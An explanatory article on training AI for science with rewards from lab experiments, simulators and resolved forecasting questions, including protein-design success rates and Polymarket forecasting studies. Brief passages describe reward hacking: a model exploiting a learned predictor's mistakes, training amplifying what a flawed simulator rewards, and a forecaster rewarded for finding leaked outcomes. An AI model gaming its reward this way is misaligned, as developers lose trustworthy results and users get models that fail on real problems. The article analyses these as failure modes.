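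Experimenters also supplied the test. In a regular competition called CASP, entrants predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. The first AlphaFold led the field there in 2018 but wasn't accurate enough to be scientifically useful. The team needed a new design as well as good data to reach atomic-level accuracy, which AlphaFold 2 did in 2020.

Kohli says protein folding suited AI because it had a huge space of possible answers, a clear measure of success and plenty of training data. Many scientific problems have the first two, but far fewer have enough data. For protein folding, thousands of scientists took several decades to produce data in a form that others could use. Researchers still don't fully know how proteins change shape or what they do in the body, even with AlphaFold's predictions.

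### Laboratories in the loop

A laboratory can also test answers that a model has just produced. This has gone furthest in protein design, where the task is to invent a small protein, called a minibinder, that sticks to a chosen target. Many medicines work by sticking to a protein in the body, and a laboratory can measure whether a design sticks to its target.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. The designs were meant to bind to five target proteins, which Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, lists as PD-L1, IL-7Rα, TrkA, VEGF-A and IL-17A. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for 35 of 322 designs (10.9%), including at least one for each target.

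According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, and specialized models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which designs to test. The report also cites a 19% success rate from the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model. GPT-6 did much better at redesigning parts of antibodies, which is an easier task because the original antibodies already worked. Of 182 new versions of small antibodies, 128 bound their targets, as did 179 of 272 antibody fragments.

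Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a larger campaign in which Claude ran existing specialized models by itself for a day or two at a time. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets. Anthropic puts the typical rate at 10–15%. Success rates ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the target. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, whose smooth surface offers little to hold on to, was confirmed to bind. Biohub reports rates of 36–88% for minibinders from its own specialized model, but on a different set of five targets, so these percentages can't be used to rank the models.

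Models can now produce designs far faster than laboratories can test them. 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026) describes another Anthropic project in which Claude generated 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours. Only 211 of them were tested in the laboratory, and 17 met the standard set for binding.

Automation should increase the number of tests, but robots need detailed instructions. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) reports that setting up an experiment on an automated laboratory robot is surprisingly slow. The laboratory built an AI system called AutoLabs to translate a scientist's goals into commands for the robot.

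Some companies are building laboratories mainly to produce training data. The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality* describes two of them, Periodic Labs and Radical AI. Both believe the scientific literature contains too little high-quality experimental data to train models for physics and chemistry, and plan to use the results of their own experiments as rewards. Periodic Labs hopes to find a high-temperature superconductor, and Radical AI has a contract with the US Air Force to develop alloys for hypersonic aircraft.

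Datamation's *Periodic Labs Powers Up for 'Scientific AI Advances'* reports that Periodic Labs raised $300 million and is starting with the physical sciences, where it considers experiments relatively fast and easy to verify. Its co-founder William Fedus says that laboratories also produce valuable negative results, which scientists seldom publish. Anthropic, for example, published results for the 966 designs that didn't bind as well as the 354 that did, so a model can learn from both.

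### Testing a model and training it

OpenAI and Anthropic presented their protein results as tests of what their models could already do. While a test needs only enough experiments to estimate a success rate, training needs enough to identify which of the model's choices led to success. Training also has to use the results to update the model's weights.

Suppose a developer used binding as the reward, with eight designs in each group. At OpenAI's success rate of 10.9%, all eight would fail in about 40% of groups, and the model would learn nothing from those groups. At Anthropic's 27%, all eight would fail in only about 8% of groups. These figures assume that every target is equally difficult, but almost all the wasted experiments would actually be on the hardest targets, where new knowledge is most valuable.

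Test results can become training data later. Anthropic released its prompts, designs and laboratory measurements, so other developers can train on them. The two largest public collections together contain about 5,700 designs, and Anthropic's campaign increases that number by almost a quarter. But a fair test of a model trained on these results would need new targets. The same applies to BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks on interpreting laboratory data that OpenAI's *Research* page lists as a benchmark.

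### Eighty thousand experiments

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a developer has 10,000 design tasks and wants eight attempts at each, at $100 per experiment:

10,000 × 8 = 80,000 experiments

80,000 × $100 = $8 million.

A large AI company could easily afford this. The $300 million that Periodic Labs raised would pay for 37 such sets.

The delay is harder to deal with. If each test takes two weeks and the model must learn from each set of results before it makes the next designs, the developer can complete about 26 rounds a year. In Yue and colleagues' experiment with mathematics problems, training ran for 450 steps, which would take more than 17 years at one step every two weeks.

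Twist Bioscience's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* reports that the company tested 1,260 of Claude's designs in less than three weeks. At three weeks per batch of that size, testing 80,000 designs one batch after another would take more than three and a half years. Many batches could run at once, but each result would still take time to reach the model.

Pooling many designs in one experiment can make each test much cheaper. Manifold Bio (2026) announced that it had tested a million designs against 127 targets in a single experiment and found binders for 68% of the targets. An experiment of that size would have more than enough room for the 80,000 designs in the example. But pooling wouldn't necessarily shorten the wait, and few kinds of experiment can be pooled like this. If each attempt required a new protein structure at $100,000, 80,000 attempts would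 cost $8 billion.

A developer can get more training from each round of experiments by training a second model to predict the laboratory's results. The main model then trains against those predictions until the next results arrive. As with other model judges, the main model may learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes. New experiments would expose some of those mistakes, but only every two weeks.

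Experiments also produce errors. Suppose 11% of designs bind, and a test correctly identifies 90% of them but wrongly identifies 5% of the rest as binders. Out of 1,000 designs, the test would identify 99 true binders and about 45 false ones, so nearly a third of the rewards would go to designs that don't bind. Repeating the test would double the cost and still miss errors that recur for the same reason each time. Anthropic discarded its results for a sixteenth target because the target protein clumped together and stuck to things indiscriminately.

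### What simulators save

A simulator replaces the experiment with a calculation. It can return an answer in seconds, and a developer can run it millions of times. A Go simulator is perfectly accurate because the rules fully define the game, but a scientific simulator is only as accurate as the theory and approximations behind it.

Google DeepMind's GNoME, which searches for new materials, shows how much time this can save. Scientists know the laws of quantum chemistry well, but using them to calculate the properties of one material takes a lot of computation. Kohli explains that GNoME learned to approximate those calculations from about 48,000 known stable materials, 20,000 found by experiments and 28,000 by earlier computations. It then proposed 2.2 million new materials and predicted that 380,000 would be stable. Evaluating so many candidates by traditional means would have taken centuries.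 Someone still has to make the promising ones in a laboratory to find out whether they have the predicted properties.

Even a simulator that is usually right can give mostly wrong recommendations when good answers are rare. If 100 of a million candidates would work, a simulator that accepts 90% of the good candidates and 1% of the bad ones would accept 90 good ones and about 10,000 bad ones, so less than 1% of its recommendations would work. It would still be very useful for choosing experiments, since the laboratory would have about 10,000 candidates to test instead of a million. Using it as a training reward would be dangerous, because nearly every design it rewarded would fail, and training would produce more designs with the features that led it to accept bad ones.

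A simulator can also leave out things that matter in the laboratory. Claude screened its designs by computer for signs that they would bind, dissolve and be easy for cells to produce, yet 73% of those it submitted did not bind. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* says that computer-only tests of protein models often have limited value, because a better score may not mean the model is more useful in practice. The same caution applies to one result OpenAI announced in November. On MotifBench, a computational benchmark, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, but no laboratory had tested them.

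Silver and Sutton include measurements from a materials simulator among their grounded rewards. Using a simulator makes sense when people know the underlying laws but can't work out all their consequences, as in quantum chemistry. A model can then find materials that no expert would have thought of. When the laws themselves are unknown or wrong, the simulator reproduces the experts' mistakes. For example, a stomach simulator built in 1980 would have shown stress and acid causing ulcers, because experts didn't yet know that bacteria cause many of them.

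### Questions that answer themselves

Real events supply the answers to forecasting questions, without a laboratory or a simulator. Nobody knows for certain today whether a central bank will cut interest rates next month, but the bank's decision will settle the question. A developer can take questions that events have already settled, hide the outcomes, and train a model to predict them from the information available beforehand.

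The reward has to encourage honest probabilities. A common choice is the Brier score,

Σ (p_k − y_k)²,

where p_k is the probability the model gave to outcome k, and y_k is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. Lower is better, so the reward is the score with a minus sign. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A model that says 70% gets 0.18 if it happens and 0.98 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.42. A model that says 100% gets 0 or 2, for an average of 0.60. Honesty therefore pays, even though nobody ever finds out that the true chance was 70%.

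Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open Chinese model, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model could search for news articles, read them and run calculations before it answered. It forecast most events on several different dates, so the 1,028 outcomes provided rewards for 3,965 forecasting tasks. The researchers then tested it on 230 later events:

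| Forecaster | Most likely outcome correct | Brier score | Probability given to the actual outcome, relative to the market's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 22.9% | 0.771 | 48% |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 41.6% | 0.731 | 48% |
| GLM-4.5-Air after training | 50.5% | 0.626 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 | 69% |

The last column converts the researchers' comparison with the market into a typical ratio. If the market gave the actual outcome 60%, the trained model would typically have given it about 40%. Training made the model much better, but Polymarket traders were still clearly ahead. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which could read only a fixed collection of news. None of the models tested was among the strongest of late 2026, so the strongest may be closer to the market or ahead of it.

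In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on more than 2,100 Polymarket questions. It scored 0.254 on a version of the Brier score, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. With only 265 test questions, a difference of 0.002 means the two performed about equally. The small model's advantage over other models was largest on questions where the market odds did not clearly favor one outcome, but it had no such advantage over the market.

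Ye and colleagues also tested where their model's improvement came from. They had other models make forecasts using the articles their model had found before and after training. The trained version's articles improved the Brier score by only 0.011 to 0.016. When both versions read the same articles, the trained one scored better by about 0.06, and with no articles it scored better by 0.035. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into sensible probabilities, which is valuable but different from discovering something the experts don't know.

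Dividing rewards by their spread, as group-relative training usually does, can make a forecasting model overconfident. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the model's forecasts vary slightly around 70%. The spread of their scores is proportional to 0.3 if the event happens and 0.7 if it doesn't. Dividing by the spread gives extra weight to the first case, so training initially aims for

(0.7/0.3) / (0.7/0.3 + 0.3/0.7) ≈ 84%

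instead of 70%. When Ye and colleagues left out the division, the model picked the right outcome about as often, but its probabilities were more accurate. *Future-as-Label* (2026) also leaves it out. It compares four forecasts of each event with their average and scores them by the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

### Keeping the answers hidden

A forecasting model can answer correctly without forecasting if it has memorised the outcome or can look it up. Training would then reward it for finding leaks, and it would do badly on real questions about the future. Ye and colleagues used only training events from after the model's public release on 28 July 2025, so it couldn't have memorised the outcomes. For each forecast, the search tool returned only articles available by the forecast date. The test events came from March to May 2026, later than the training events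 and after the knowledge cutoffs or release dates of all the models compared. Afifi and colleagues let their model search the web and filtered the results in several layers to remove anything published after the question's cutoff.

These precautions limit the supply of questions. A model released last week has only a week of events it can't have seen, so a developer has to wait for more events or use an older model. Prediction markets also cover a fairly narrow range of subjects. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) addresses this by generating questions from daily news. Its questions have no fixed list of possible outcomes, so the model has to think of the answer as well as estimate its probability.

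Scientific results could supply questions too. A model could predict the outcome of an experiment before the laboratory finishes it, at no extra cost to the laboratory. But each outcome is only one piece of evidence about how good the forecast was. When an event with a 10% chance happens, training penalises a model that correctly called it unlikely. These errors average out over thousands of independent events, but not over a thousand questions that all depend on the same election.

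### Discoveries that take decades to judge

Some of the most important outcomes arrive too late to train on. Peyton Rous reported in 1911 that something smaller than a cell, later identified as a virus, could cause cancer in chickens, but he didn't receive the Nobel Prize until 1966. Marshall and Warren waited more than twenty years for theirs. AlphaFold 2's success was unusually quick to recognise because CASP could compare its predictions with measured structures straight away. Four years later, in 2024, Kohli's colleagues Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold.

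An experiment can show within weeks that a result is real without showing that it matters. The result's importance depends on what other people later build on it, which also makes research taste hard to reward. A developer who can't wait has to use earlier signs, such as citations or other scientists' opinions, which can be wrong in the same way as any other expert judgement. In 1911, for example, most cancer researchers doubted that Rous's discovery had much to do with human cancer.
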